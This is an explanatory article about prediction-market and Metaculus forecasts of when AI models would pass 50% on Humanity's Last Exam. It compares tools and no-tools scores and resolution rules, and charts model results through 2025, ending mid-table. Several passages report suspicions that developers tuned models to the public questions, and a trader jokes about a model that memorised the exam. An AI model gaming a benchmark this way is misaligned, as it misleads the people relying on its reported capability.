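# Forecasts of when AI would pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam

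## The exam, its several scores, and how the questions were worded

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 academic questions for testing AI models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit research group, built it with Scale AI, an American company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. They released it in January 2025, when the best models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and the rest ranges from chemistry to classics. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026).

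By the spring of 2025, people on several forecasting websites were predicting how high the scores would climb by the end of the year. They watched the 50% level most closely. AI models have since passed it, but whether they did so in 2025 or 2026 depends on which score you count, and the question writers did not all choose the same one.

### Making and marking the exam

CAIS and Scale AI offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers tested each submission on several leading language models before any reviewer read it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better than chance. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*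 (*Nature*, 2026), CAIS, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium report more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed this test. Expert reviewers narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates, and the final set came from those.

The models of January 2025 did badly partly because the organisers had removed questions that such models could answer, as the *Nature* article acknowledges. A starting score of 8% therefore reflected this filter as well as the models' ability, and gave forecasters little basis for a trend line.

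The organisers did not expect reviewers to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After the release they paid members of the public to report faulty questions, and on 3 April 2025 they finalised the exam at 2,500 questions. Early descriptions give the original size as 3,000 questions, while Scale AI's results page, *Humanity's Last Exam* (the Scale leaderboard), gives 2,700 public ones. According to that page, the organisers removed errors and also looked for questions that a web search could answer. They ran models with and without search, and where a model succeeded only with search, a person examined the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find online. This check could catch only questions whose answers the search models of early 2025 could find, so a better search tool might still find answers to some of the remaining questions. The organisers took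 some replacements from a reserve pool. Scores on the new version stayed close to those on the old one.

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* now also announces HLE-Rolling, a version that CAIS keeps correcting and updating with harder questions.

The model being tested gives a final answer and a confidence level, and a second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, checks the answer against the key. Scale AI warns that a different judge or prompt could change the verdict in borderline cases, such as when it is unclear how precise a number must be. The organisers also hold a private set of questions, meant to show whether a model has memorised the public ones, but Scale AI marks only the public questions.

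Each score on the leaderboard has a 95% confidence interval. The published margins match the standard formula for a proportion, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For o1, an OpenAI model that scored 8.0%, the formula gives a margin of 1.1 percentage points. The margin is widest at a score of 50%, where it is about 2 points, so a model at 51% is not distinguishable from one at 50%. Under the forecasting questions, a score of 50.1% counts as passing 50% regardless of the margin. The interval reflects only the chance involved in which questions are in the exam, not mistakes in the answer key or the choice of judge.

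In their first paper, in January 2025, the exam's makers called it "plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy on HLE" by the end of that year, because models had gone from near zero to near-perfect scores on earlier tests within a short time. Live Science quoted the forecast again in 2026. "Plausible" could mean a 20% chance or a 60% one, and the makers did not specify whether a model could use a search engine. The *Nature* version of January 2026 includes the remark about earlier tests but omits the one about 50%. This doesn't necessarily mean the makers had become less confident, since the deadline had passed by the time the article appeared.

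### One model, several scores

A model can take the exam unaided, which yields a no-tools score, or with web search and the ability to run code, which yields a with-tools score. Scale AI's description of its method includes a prompt, a question and a judge but no search or code, so the scores on its leaderboard are best read as no-tools scores.

About 14% of the questions need an image. A full-set score includes them, and a text-only score leaves them out, sometimes because the model cannot read images. Comparing the two kinds of score can mislead. For example, the *Nature* article lists DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, at 8.5% and o1 at 8.0%, with a note that DeepSeek R1 took only the text questions.

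Scores can also depend on who ran the test. A developer picks its own prompt, judge and computing budget, while an outside body can apply one procedure to every model. Traders disagreed about this on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a market about a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had reported 32% for o3-mini, using its own set-up and Python. A trader called bens objected that this was more than double what the research group Epoch AI had measured, and that comparing scores obtained under different conditions was meaningless. Another trader, Bayesian, thought OpenAI's result was genuine and should count, because the thing worth measuring is increasingly what an AI system can do with everything built around the model.

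The setup around the model may include running many copies of it on the same problem and having them compare their attempts before settling on one answer. The FrontierMath market's rules exclude a different practice, in which a grader with the answer key picks out whichever attempt was right.

Suppose a company releases a model called Larch. The scores below would all be honest ones.

| Test of Larch | Correct answers | Score |
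|---|---|---|
| Outside tester, no tools, full set | 1,100 of 2,500 | 44.0% |
| The same run, text questions only | 1,000 of 2,150 | 46.5% |
| Developer, with tools, full set | 1,300 of 2,500 | 52.0% |
| Developer, many agents with tools, text questions only | 1,225 of 2,150 | 57.0% |

Whether Larch has passed 50% depends on the row.

### From a price to a chance

On Manifold, people trade in a play currency called mana. A share in an answer pays one mana if the answer proves right, so a price of 0.55 mana, shown as 55%, means that traders collectively put the chance at about 55%. Polymarket and Kalshi work the same way with real money, so a price of 55 cents for a contract that pays $1 implies roughly the same chance. Real stakes give traders a stronger reason to correct a bad price, although fees and the long wait for a payout can keep the price a few points away from what they believe.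 Metaculus has no trading. Each forecaster spreads probability over the possible scores, and the site combines these forecasts into a community prediction, shown as a median with lower and upper quartiles.

Nearly all the questions about HLE are about what the score will be by a fixed date. The chance of passing 50% by that date is easiest to read when the question lists score thresholds, as in Manifold's *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?*, created by the user SG. At one point in 2025, its probabilities were 93% for a score above 25%, 55% for above 50% and 18% for above 75%, which implies a 37% chance of a score between 50% and 75%. The page also showed an "expected" score of 53.8%, which is an average over possible results, not a probability. That figure is also unreliable, since later in the year, with the lower thresholds gone from the list, Manifold displayed an expected score of minus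 16%.

Bayesian's Manifold question, *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam*, used brackets ten points wide, so the probability of a score of at least 50% is the sum of the brackets from 50% upwards. In one snapshot, those five brackets stood at 22%, 16%, 10%, 5% and 4%, for a total of 57%.

When only 14 people had forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025), question 31875 on the site, the median was 64.6% and the quartiles were 50.6% and 75.1%. A quarter of the probability lies below the lower quartile, so these forecasters put the chance of passing 50% at slightly more than three in four. A sidebar on Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2025), a question about another benchmark, lists the same HLE question with 60 forecasters and a median of 50.1%, which implies about even odds of passing 50%.

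A forecast of the best score by a fixed date also partly forecasts when AI will pass 50%. The best score on record never falls, so a 55% chance that it exceeds 50% by 31 December 2025 is also a 55% chance that AI first passes 50% on or before that day. That puts the median date for passing 50% shortly before the end of 2025.

No one on these sites appears to have asked directly when AI would reach 50%, but Manifold users did ask about higher scores. In Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score*, traders put 26% on a date before 2026 and 27% on 2026 itself, so the median was late 2026. In Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score*, the median was around the start of 2029. Neither price is strong evidence, since the first market had 12 traders and the second five. The 26% also seems inconsistent with SG's market, where traders put only 18% on a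 score above 75% by the same deadline. Any model that reaches 85% has also passed 75%, so either the two snapshots come from different months or one of the markets was badly mispriced.

### Three questions about 2025

SG promised to settle on the highest accuracy of "any AI model on the full, multi-modal" exam by the end of 2025, as reported on the Scale leaderboard "or other credible sources". The words "full, multi-modal" exclude text-only scores. SG did not mention tools or specify which source took priority. If Larch had scored 44% on the Scale leaderboard and 52% in its developer's announcement, SG could have defended either figure, although "highest" favours the second. SG also did not say whether a developer counts as a credible source on its own model.

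Bayesian did set an order. The Scale leaderboard would decide if it was still up to date at the end of 2025, and otherwise a consensus of reliable sources or of Manifold's moderators would. Bayesian also specified the multimodal version of the exam and put boundary scores in the higher bracket, so 50.0% would count as 50–60%, though it would fall short of SG's "Above 50%". Under Bayesian's rules, Larch's score is 44% as long as Scale AI keeps its leaderboard current, because Scale's method determines whether tools are allowed. If the leaderboard falls out of date, Larch's 52% could count instead. Bayesian did not specify whether missing one December release would make it out of date, or whether it would have to miss several months of releases.

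These rules refer to the leaderboard because of a worry about cheating. A trader called mathvc pointed out that the questions were public and that developers would tune their models to them. Bayesian had no good answer to the question of who would judge whether a high score came from memorised answers, so the two agreed to rely on Scale AI, which they expected not to list an obviously overfitted model. Bayesian later removed personal discretion from the rules too, after noticing that he or she was building up a decent stake in the outcome.

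In the comments on Manifold, a user called Metastable asked whether models that use tools or search the web were eligible. The trader mathvc said they clearly were, since an AI with tools is still an AI. Another trader, jim, asked whether that included a live chat with human experts. In reply, mathvc ruled out human help but not the web, because one could copy the internet into a giant database and give the model that instead. But jim thought this missed the point, because a model that looks things up, in a database or online, relies less on its own knowledge and more on other people's.

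They disagreed about what the exam measures, and the thread ended without a ruling. If the score measures what a model knows and can reason out, jim is right to want search excluded. If it measures what a user can get from an AI product, mathvc's reading is the natural one. The exam's makers had tried to avoid this issue by choosing questions that a quick search would not answer, but they missed some at first and removed them in April.

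Bayesian could have used a clearer rule on tools and internet access. Bayesian had adapted the market from one that Manifold itself ran, apparently on FrontierMath, and the rules of Manifold's FrontierMath market permit tools in general but treat internet access as an unfair advantage if the humans in the comparison lack it. The rules of another Manifold market, *Will AI achieve 85% or higher on the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark*, are only partly clear. They permit unlimited computing, and therefore a system of many agents, but forbid "external assistance", which may or may not include a search engine.

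The title of Metaculus question 31875 specifies the best score "by an AI on the full Humanity's Last Exam" before 2026. The word "full" rules out Larch's two text-only scores, but either 44% or 52% could still count, because the title doesn't say whether the model may use a browser or whether the developer or an outsider must run the test. Forecasters who gave the same median could therefore have had different kinds of score in mind. The 2026 questions could be narrower. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), for example, specified a single table, the CAIS dashboard, and the hour at which to read it.

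## January to July 2025: from OpenAI Deep Research to Grok 4 Heavy

CAIS and Scale AI posted their paper on the exam on 24 January 2025. At the time, OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models able to take the whole test, scored about 9%. Over the next six months, the highest score any developer reported rose to 50.7%, but the forecasting questions about 2025 stayed open because that score excluded exam questions with images.

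Bayesian's Manifold market probably opened within days of the exam's release, since its earliest commenters were still guessing how o3, OpenAI's next large model, would do. A trader called qumeric thought it would surely get more than 20%. Another replied that o3 would probably do much better than GPT-4o, an older model that scored about 3%, but might not if the exam mostly rewarded knowledge. Someone else called anything above 30% "scary territory" that would make them rethink their beliefs about artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

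### Deep Research

On 2 February 2025, OpenAI reported in *Introducing deep research* that Deep Research had scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam. Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature that browses the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report. It ran on a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained on hard tasks requiring a web browser and Python, and the model could use both during the exam.

The same announcement lists GPT-4o at 3.3%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.3% and o1 at 9.1%. The best earlier score was o3-mini's 13.0% on its high setting, but that covered only the text questions. Deep Research doubled that score and nearly tripled o1's, the best earlier score on the full set.

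Deep Research was also the only system on the list with a browser. OpenAI gave no score for the same model without browsing, so it is unclear how much of the gain over o1 came from web searches and how much from a better model, though both probably helped. The largest gains were in chemistry, the humanities and social sciences, and mathematics. A web search seems more likely to help with a question about an ancient text than with an original calculation.

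The 26.6% may be slightly too high. Deep Research was tested on the first version of the exam, before easily searched questions were removed in April. Scale AI found similar scores after the removal, but the models it tested apparently worked without search, so their results don't show how Deep Research would have done. The questions and answers were also already public when OpenAI announced the score. OpenAI blocked several websites that carried leaked answers to GAIA, another benchmark in the announcement, but didn't mention doing the same for HLE.

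How far Deep Research's score of 26.6% moved forecasts is unknown. No price history from February appears to survive for Bayesian's market. Metaculus's question and SG's market both opened after Deep Research's release, so forecasters could take the score into account from the start. Metaculus opened its question on 18 March, and the background text of SG's market cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in late February.

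SG doesn't seem to have given Deep Research much weight. The background text lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 8.93%, among the top models but omits Deep Research. By early April, a trader on SG's Manifold page was asking whether "Above 10%" could now resolve, based on a new Scale leaderboard score of 18.81% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The next-best score in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), as updated on 10 April, was 9.15%. The leaderboard's best score had thus also doubled, two months after OpenAI's announcement and from a much lower base.

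### Two markets, two prices

By about 24 May, 66 people had traded in Bayesian's Manifold market, and by about 1 August, 77 had. The table gives the market's prices at around both dates.

| Best score by the end of 2025 | About 24 May | About 1 August |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 20–30% | 15% | 6% |
| 30–40% | 22% | 13% |
| 40–50% | 20% | 22% |
| 50–60% | 13% | 22% |
| 60–70% | 9% | 16% |
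| 70–80% | 6% | 10% |
| 80–90% | 5% | 5% |
| 90–100% | 4% | 4% |
| **50% or above** | **37%** | **57%** |

These brackets imply an expected score of about 47% for May and 54% for August. Both estimates come from multiplying the midpoint of each ten-point bracket by its probability (25 × 0.15, 35 × 0.22 and so on) and adding the results.

Around 25 May, traders in SG's Manifold market gave "Above 50%" a 55% chance, 18 points more than traders in Bayesian's market gave at nearly the same time.

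A trader could have tried to profit from this gap by buying 100 shares in each of Bayesian's top five brackets for 37 mana and 100 "No" shares on SG's "Above 50%" for 45 mana. If the two markets resolved the same way, the trader would have received 100 mana for the 82 spent. Both bets would have lost if SG settled above 50% and Bayesian below it. This could happen if a developer reported a high with-tools score that SG accepted from "other credible sources", while the Scale leaderboard, Bayesian's preferred source, stayed under 50%. If both prices were right, that outcome had about an 18% chance.

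It's doubtful that many traders had reasoned this way. The only comment on SG's page at that point was about Gemini's score on the Scale leaderboard. Traders also priced "Above 25%" at 93%, and it would have been close to 100% if they had been confident that OpenAI's 26.6% counted.

Small trades can also move prices in small markets. In early April, the Manifold market on when AI would reach 85% had 11 traders and an 18% chance for 2025. By the middle of the month the chance had risen to 26%, after one more person had joined and 25 more mana had been traded. SG's and Bayesian's markets were far bigger, at about 46,000 and 53,000 mana, so a 25-mana bet would hardly have moved them. They may still have attracted different people, and nobody was obliged to keep their prices in line with each other.

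The dates of these prices are approximate as well. Some time before late May, a trader complained that an expected score of 53.6 on Bayesian's market seemed "quite high". SG's market showed 53.8. Perhaps the two markets matched earlier in the spring and only Bayesian's had fallen since, or SG's price was older than its date suggests. The difference in wording justifies a somewhat higher price on SG's market, but 18 points seems too much for wording alone to explain. The safest reading is that in late May, Manifold traders put the chance of passing 50% in 2025 between 37% and 55%.

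### Grok 4 Heavy

In early July, leaked benchmark scores for Grok 4, the next model from Elon Musk's xAI, began to circulate. TestingCatalog's *Grok 4 benchmarks leak with 45% score on Humanity Last Exam* listed 35% on HLE and 45% with reasoning, although these figures might have been placeholders.

xAI launched the model on 9 July. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company called Grok 4 Heavy "the first model to score 50% on Humanity's Last Exam". Grok 4 Heavy runs several copies of Grok 4 on the same problem and compares their work. Further down the page, xAI gave the exact score as 50.7% and specified that it covered only the text questions. The other scores from xAI's tests appear in Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*.

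| System | Tools | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | None | Full set | 25.4% |
| Grok 4 | Web search and code | Full set | 38.6% |
| Grok 4 Heavy | Web search and code | Full set | 44.4% |
| Grok 4 Heavy | Web search and code | Text only | 50.7% |

The best rival with tools, Google's Gemini Pro, scored 26.9%, almost the same as Deep Research five months earlier, so Grok 4 Heavy's 44.4% was a large step forward. Heavy was weak on questions with images. It scored 50.7% on the text-only questions, which make up 86% of the exam and so account for 43.6 of its 44.4 points. If xAI used the same setup for both scores, Heavy must have answered only about 6% of the image questions correctly.

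Even on the roughly 2,150 text questions, Grok 4 Heavy passed 50% by only about 15 correct answers, which is well within the margin of error.

These results did not settle the three questions about 2025, all of which excluded text-only scores such as the 50.7%. On the full set, Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4%, or about 1,110 correct answers, 140 short of half. Even that score might not count, because Bayesian would look first at the Scale leaderboard, where xAI's results had not appeared when Scientific American reported on the launch. On 7 August, the highest score Scale AI listed for any model was 25.3%.

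People were soon betting on whether Scale AI would list a high score for Grok 4. Two days after the launch, Manifold traders gave it a 1% chance of debuting at 45% or more within a month, according to Scientific American. Those odds are weak evidence of how much traders trusted xAI, because the company had claimed only 44.4%. A Polymarket question set a more useful bar of 40%, with a deadline of 15 August. The trading record in Struct's *Grok 4 scores above 40 on Humanity’s Last Exam* shows 296 traders and a volume of $80,000, with "Yes" shares costing 5 cents or less in the latest trades. Those trades may date from the last days before the deadline, so they aren't good evidence of what people expected in July.

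Some observers doubted the scores. The LessWrong post *Grok 4 Various Things* contrasts xAI's 44% with the 24% measured by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The two scores probably aren't directly comparable. The 24% is for Grok 4, not Grok 4 Heavy, and is close to the 25.4% that xAI reported for Grok 4 without tools. If Artificial Analysis also tested without tools, its result supports that figure.

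The post's broader complaint is that xAI trained Grok 4 with benchmark scores as a main goal, and that the model did better on tests than in real use. There was some evidence for this, as Epoch AI measured 12–14% for Grok 4 on FrontierMath and 19% for OpenAI's o4-mini. But the forecasting questions were only about the score on Humanity's Last Exam, so if developers were training for exams like it, a high score by December became more likely.

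### Forecasts after Grok 4

By about 1 August, traders in Bayesian's market put the chance of a score of at least 50% at 57%, up from 37%. Probability moved from the brackets between 20% and 40% to those between 50% and 80%, while the two highest brackets did not change.

Grok 4 probably accounts for part of the rise, but two prices ten weeks apart are not enough to tell how much. Traders may have started buying when the scores leaked, or for reasons unrelated to xAI. The expected score of 54% in August was also close to the 53.6 that the trader had complained about, so the market may only have recovered what it had lost during the spring.

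In August, traders priced the chance of a final score below 40% at about 21%, so they weren't treating xAI's 44.4% as a minimum. That price makes sense only if they thought the chance that xAI's result would not count was at least that high.

Without tools, the best full-set score that developers reported had risen from 9.1% for o1 to 25.4% for Grok 4, or about 3 points a month. At that pace it would reach roughly 43% by the end of the year. With tools, the best score had risen from 26.6% to 44.4%, or about 3.4 points a month, which would lead to around 64%. A forecaster who extended these trends would therefore have expected AI to pass 50% in 2025 with tools but not without them. Neither extrapolation is very reliable, and the one with tools is especially weak because nearly all of the gain came with a single launch.

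The trader who found 53.6 too high expected less for a different reason. He or she thought the "neural scaling laws" were "coming home to roost", apparently meaning that adding computing power was producing smaller and smaller improvements. Grok 4 was some evidence against this. xAI said it had used over ten times as much computing power as before in the reinforcement learning stage, where a model learns from rewards for good answers, and that performance had kept improving smoothly.

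A model could get a high score without being equally capable. A trader called Ziddletwix joked about entering a model that had memorised the exam, and suggested that Scale AI might leave the score up with a disapproving footnote. Another trader thought the market price already reflected any weakness in the screening. This possibility may partly explain why the 90–100% bracket stood at 4% in both May and August, when no model was close to scoring that high.

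The median forecast on Metaculus was 64.6% with 14 forecasters and 55.4% with 24. The dates of these figures are unreliable, but the number of forecasters grows over time, so the median almost certainly fell. The lower figure could be from before or after the launch of Grok 4.

With so few forecasters, ten newcomers with lower forecasts could have caused the whole drop without anyone changing their mind. The scoring date may also have mattered, because Metaculus set it for 22 March, four days after the question opened, which gave people a reason to forecast early and less reason to update later. A median of 55.4% still implies a better-than-even chance of passing 50%, and it is close to the median of about 53% in Bayesian's market on 1 August.

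## August 2025 to January 2026: GPT-5, Gemini 3 and the settling of the 2025 questions

OpenAI released GPT-5 about a week after traders in Bayesian's market put the chance of a score of at least 50% at 57%. GPT-5 did not raise the with-tools record. Google's Gemini 3 raised it by 1.4 points in November, and by early December traders in SG's market gave "Above 50%" an 11% chance. OpenAI reported a score of 50.0% on 11 December, and the video-call company Zoom reported 53.0% on 29 December.

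### GPT-5

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presented GPT-5 on 7 August, along with GPT-5 Pro, a version that reasons for longer and along several lines in parallel. The scores below are for the full set and come from OpenAI's chart, which Stark transcribed in *GPT-5* (2025).

| System | No tools | With search and Python | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 10.4 points |
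| GPT-5 Pro | 30.7% | 42.0% | 11.3 points |

Scale AI measured GPT-5 at 25.3%, plus or minus 1.7 points, in its own test, which supports OpenAI's no-tools figure. It also ranked GPT-5 alone in first place. Scale AI ranks one model above another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap, and GPT-5's interval began at 23.6%, just above the 23.3% where the next model's ended.

With tools, GPT-5 Pro scored just below Grok 4 Heavy, as SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out. The gap was 2.4 points, or 60 questions. GPT-5 Pro also barely improved on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a browser and a computer. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists ChatGPT Agent at 41.6% on 17 July, ten fewer correct answers than GPT-5 Pro.

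Grok 4 Heavy may have had an easier test than GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI used a blocklist for GPT-5's searches, presumably to keep the model away from pages with the answers. Because copies of the exam and papers about it turn up in search engines, Zoom marks the systems whose developers mention some kind of filtering. It marks GPT-5 Pro but not Grok 4 Heavy. xAI may have filtered its searches without mentioning it, so the missing mark doesn't show that Grok 4 Heavy's 44.4% was inflated. But a forecaster who distrusted that score had reason to treat GPT-5 Pro's 42% as the real record.

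No price from the weeks just after the launch appears to survive for either Manifold market, so it's unknown how traders reacted to GPT-5.

### Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, the launch announcement introduced by Pichai, reports that the model scored 37.5% without tools and that Deep Think, a mode of the same model that explores several hypotheses at once, scored 41.0%. Only safety testers had access to Deep Think at the time. Subscribers got it on 4 December (Doshi, 2025, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*).

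Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.8% with search and code execution, according to AI Stats, a site that collects developers' results. Google's launch announcement gave only a score without tools for Deep Think. If tools had added 8.3 points, as they did for Gemini 3 Pro, Deep Think would have reached about 49%.

Outside testing gave Gemini 3 Pro 38.3%, slightly more than Google's own no-tools figure. Good Judgment Open cites this as the high score on the CAIS dashboard on 2 February 2026. In January, *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reported the same score at the top of the leaderboard, followed by GPT-5 at 25.3% and Grok 4 at 24.5%. It attributed the rise in scores since early 2025 to developers optimising their models for the test.

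Gemini 3 Pro therefore scored 13 points higher than GPT-5 when neither used tools, but only 1.4 points higher than Grok 4 Heavy when both did. The 1.4-point lead amounts to 35 questions and is within the margin of error.

In 2025 up to July, the best developer-reported score rose by about 3 points a month without tools and 3.4 points with them. If both trends had continued, the records on 18 November would have been about 38% without tools and 59% with them. Gemini 3 Pro almost exactly matched the trend without tools but fell 13 points short of the trend with them. So forecasters who had counted on tools to get AI past 50% had the most reason to be disappointed.

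### How the chance fell after a record

Around 6 December, traders in SG's market on Manifold gave "Above 50%" an 11% chance, down from 55% in late May. The number of traders had risen from 55 to 108, and the volume had nearly tripled to 130,000 mana.

A new record raises the chance of passing 50% by a deadline only if it narrows the gap enough for the time left. On 6 December, with 25 days left, Gemini 3 Pro with tools was 106 correct answers short of a score above 50%, and Deep Think without tools was 226 short.

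Each launch that fell short also left fewer chances before the deadline. Suppose that at the start of August a forecaster expected three major launches by the end of the year and gave each a one-in-four chance of passing 50%. The chance that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, close to the price in Bayesian's market at the time. If the forecaster kept the same odds for each remaining launch, the chance would fall to 44% after GPT-5 fell short and to 25% after Gemini 3 did.

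Traders put the probability below 25%. Some may have expected no further major launch in December, and others may have doubted that SG would accept a score achieved with tools. The two prices are more than six months apart, so they can't show how much of the fall followed GPT-5, followed Gemini 3 or came only from the passage of time.

The 11% was probably not a precise estimate either. Traders gave "Above 75%" a 5% chance, which implies a 45% chance that a system passing 50% by the end of December would also pass 75%. That is hard to believe when the best full-set score was 45.8%. Some traders may have been betting on a model that had memorised the answers, or perhaps nobody thought it worth tying up mana to correct a small mispricing. Either could also have made the price of "Above 50%" a few points too high.

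Metaculus forecasters appear to have been more optimistic, although the surviving copies of their forecasts carry no exact dates.

| Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 50.6% | 64.6% | 75.1% |
| 24 | 43.5% | 49.3% | 57.4% |
| 54 | 40.1% | 51.9% | 62.5% |
| 60 | 39.0% | 50.1% | 61.1% |

The figures for 24, 54 and 60 forecasters come from lists of similar questions on three older pages: one by elifland (2022), Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and another Metaculus page (2018). The last two rows are probably from the autumn.

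The median had also stood at 55.4% with 24 forecasters. Since the number of forecasters was the same at both medians, the change probably came at least partly from forecasters revising their views, not only from newcomers. After that, the number of forecasters more than doubled while the median stayed near 50%. The distance between the quartiles grew from 14 to 22 points, so the larger group was less certain about the result.

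The last Metaculus median still implied about even odds, far above the 11% on Manifold. Timing could explain much of this difference, because the Metaculus forecasts may date from before Gemini 3. People who forecast early and never updated could also have kept the median high. Metaculus forecasters may also have expected with-tools scores to count.

### The first claims of 50% or more

Several developers claimed at least 50% in the last two months of 2025, but some left out the questions with images. All scores below are with tools, and Grok 4 Heavy is included for comparison.

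| Date | System | Full set | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Grok 4 Heavy | 44.4% | 50.7% |
| 6 November | Kimi K2 Thinking Heavy | – | 51.0% |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | 45.8% | – |
| 26 November | DeepWriter | – | 50.9% |
| 11 December | Gemini Deep Research | 46.4% | – |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 Pro | 50.0% | – |
| 29 December | Zoom Federated AI | 53.0% | 55.2% |

The scores for Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and DeepWriter, from a company of the same name, cover only the text questions. Like Grok 4 Heavy's 50.7%, they could not settle a forecasting question about the full exam. All three scores are within 0.3 points of one another, or about six exam questions, so the text-only record also hardly moved between July and late November.

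AI Stats lists text-only and full-set scores in one column, so Grok 4 Heavy's text-only 50.7% ranks above GPT-5.2 Pro's 50%. On the full set, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 5.6 points higher.

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 50.0% with search and Python. That figure is rounded, so if OpenAI marked each of the 2,500 questions once, the model answered between 1,249 and 1,251 correctly, where half is 1,250. The standard GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 45.5% with the same tools, almost level with Gemini 3 Pro.

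Zoom's system combines models from several developers. Its score of 53.0%, which appeared two days before the deadline, was the only full-set score clearly above 50% by the end of the year. Zoom's two scores imply that the system answered about 39% of the image questions correctly, compared with around 5% for Grok 4 Heavy. Much of Zoom's lead over Grok 4 Heavy on the full set therefore came from image questions.

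Traders in SG's market set their 11% price before either December announcement. No later price seems to be available, so it's unclear whether they thought 50.0% or 53.0% would count.

### Settling the 2025 questions

It is unclear how SG's market, Bayesian's market and Metaculus question 31875 officially resolved. No final value, source, date or dispute is on record for any of them. Metaculus had scheduled its question to resolve on 1 January 2026. A leaderboard score cannot establish the official outcomes, because all three questions could have been resolved using other sources.

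One trader in SG's Manifold market had asked for "Above 25%" to be settled early. Another replied that this kind of market had to close first, but wondered whether the moderators could settle it anyway. By 6 December, both "Above 10%" and "Above 25%" had disappeared from the list, probably because someone had settled them as "yes". Doing so would not have required SG or the moderators to accept with-tools scores, because GPT-5 had already passed 25% without tools on the Scale leaderboard.

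The table shows how five scores from late 2025 would have counted if each had been the accepted result. The last column compares them with the late Metaculus forecast, which had a median of 50.1% and quartiles of 39% and 61.1%.

| Accepted score | SG's "Above 50%" | Bayesian's bracket | Late Metaculus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, no tools, outside test: 38.3% | No | 30–40% | Just below the lower quartile |
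| Deep Think, no tools: 41.0% | No | 40–50% | Between the quartiles |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with tools: 45.8% | No | 40–50% | Between the quartiles |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, with tools: 50.0% | No | 50–60% | Almost exactly the median |
| Zoom Federated AI, with tools: 53.0% | Yes | 50–60% | Between the quartiles |

If both Manifold markets had accepted OpenAI's 50.0%, AI would have reached the 50% bracket in Bayesian's and missed the threshold in SG's.

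SG could have settled on "yes" only by accepting Zoom's result. SG asked about "any AI model", so a trader holding "No" shares could have argued that Zoom's system, which was built from several companies' models, did not count. That trader could also have objected that Zoom had tested its own system. A trader holding "Yes" shares could have replied that SG had never excluded developers' results and that every other with-tools score also came from the system's developer. The first objection would have been weaker under Bayesian's rules, which refer to an "AI system", but Zoom's score would have mattered there only if the Scale leaderboard was out of date.

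A Polymarket contract shows how much the choice of source mattered. Traders bet on whether any Gemini 3 model would reach 45% on the Scale leaderboard by 31 January 2026. Google had already reported 45.8% with tools, yet in the trades listed by Struct, "Yes" sold for 0.1 cents and "No" for 99.9 cents. Those trades may come from the last days before the deadline, when there was little left to predict. Even so, traders did not expect Google's with-tools score to count.

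### Scoring the forecasts

The accuracy of the late Metaculus forecast depends on which score it is compared with. Against 38.3%, the median was 11.8 points too high, and the result fell 0.7 points below the lower quartile. That is a moderate miss, since one result in four should fall below that quartile. Against 45.8%, the median was 4.3 points too high, and the result was well inside the quartiles. Against GPT-5.2 Pro's 50.0%, the median was off by 0.1 points.

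A common way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the squared error, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. SG's two prices for "Above 50%" would score as follows.

| Price of "Above 50%" | Squared error if "no" | Squared error if "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 55%, late May | 0.3025 | 0.2025 |
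| 11%, about 6 December | 0.0121 | 0.7921 |

Moving from 55% to 11% reduced the error by 0.29 if the answer was "no" and increased it by 0.59 if the answer was "yes". On average, the lower price scores better only when the true chance of a "yes" is below 33%, halfway between the two prices. In early December, with the full-set record at 45.8% and less than four weeks left, it was reasonable to think the chance was below 33%. After 29 December, the answer depended mainly on whether SG would accept Zoom's score.

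## 2026: AI passes 50%, but not on every scoreboard at once

By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Zoom had reported full-set scores of at least 50%, both with tools. Developers appear to have first reported such a score without tools in April 2026, and Artificial Analysis first measured a no-tools score that high in June, on the text questions. In early May, the best score on the Scale leaderboard was still 46.4%. These delays mattered to forecasters because the 2026 questions on Polymarket, Kalshi and Good Judgment Open all relied on outside scoreboards, not developers' announcements.

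### The first scores of 50% or more

| Kind of score | First score of 50% or more | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, with tools, full set | GPT-5.2 Pro, 50.0% | 11 December 2025 |
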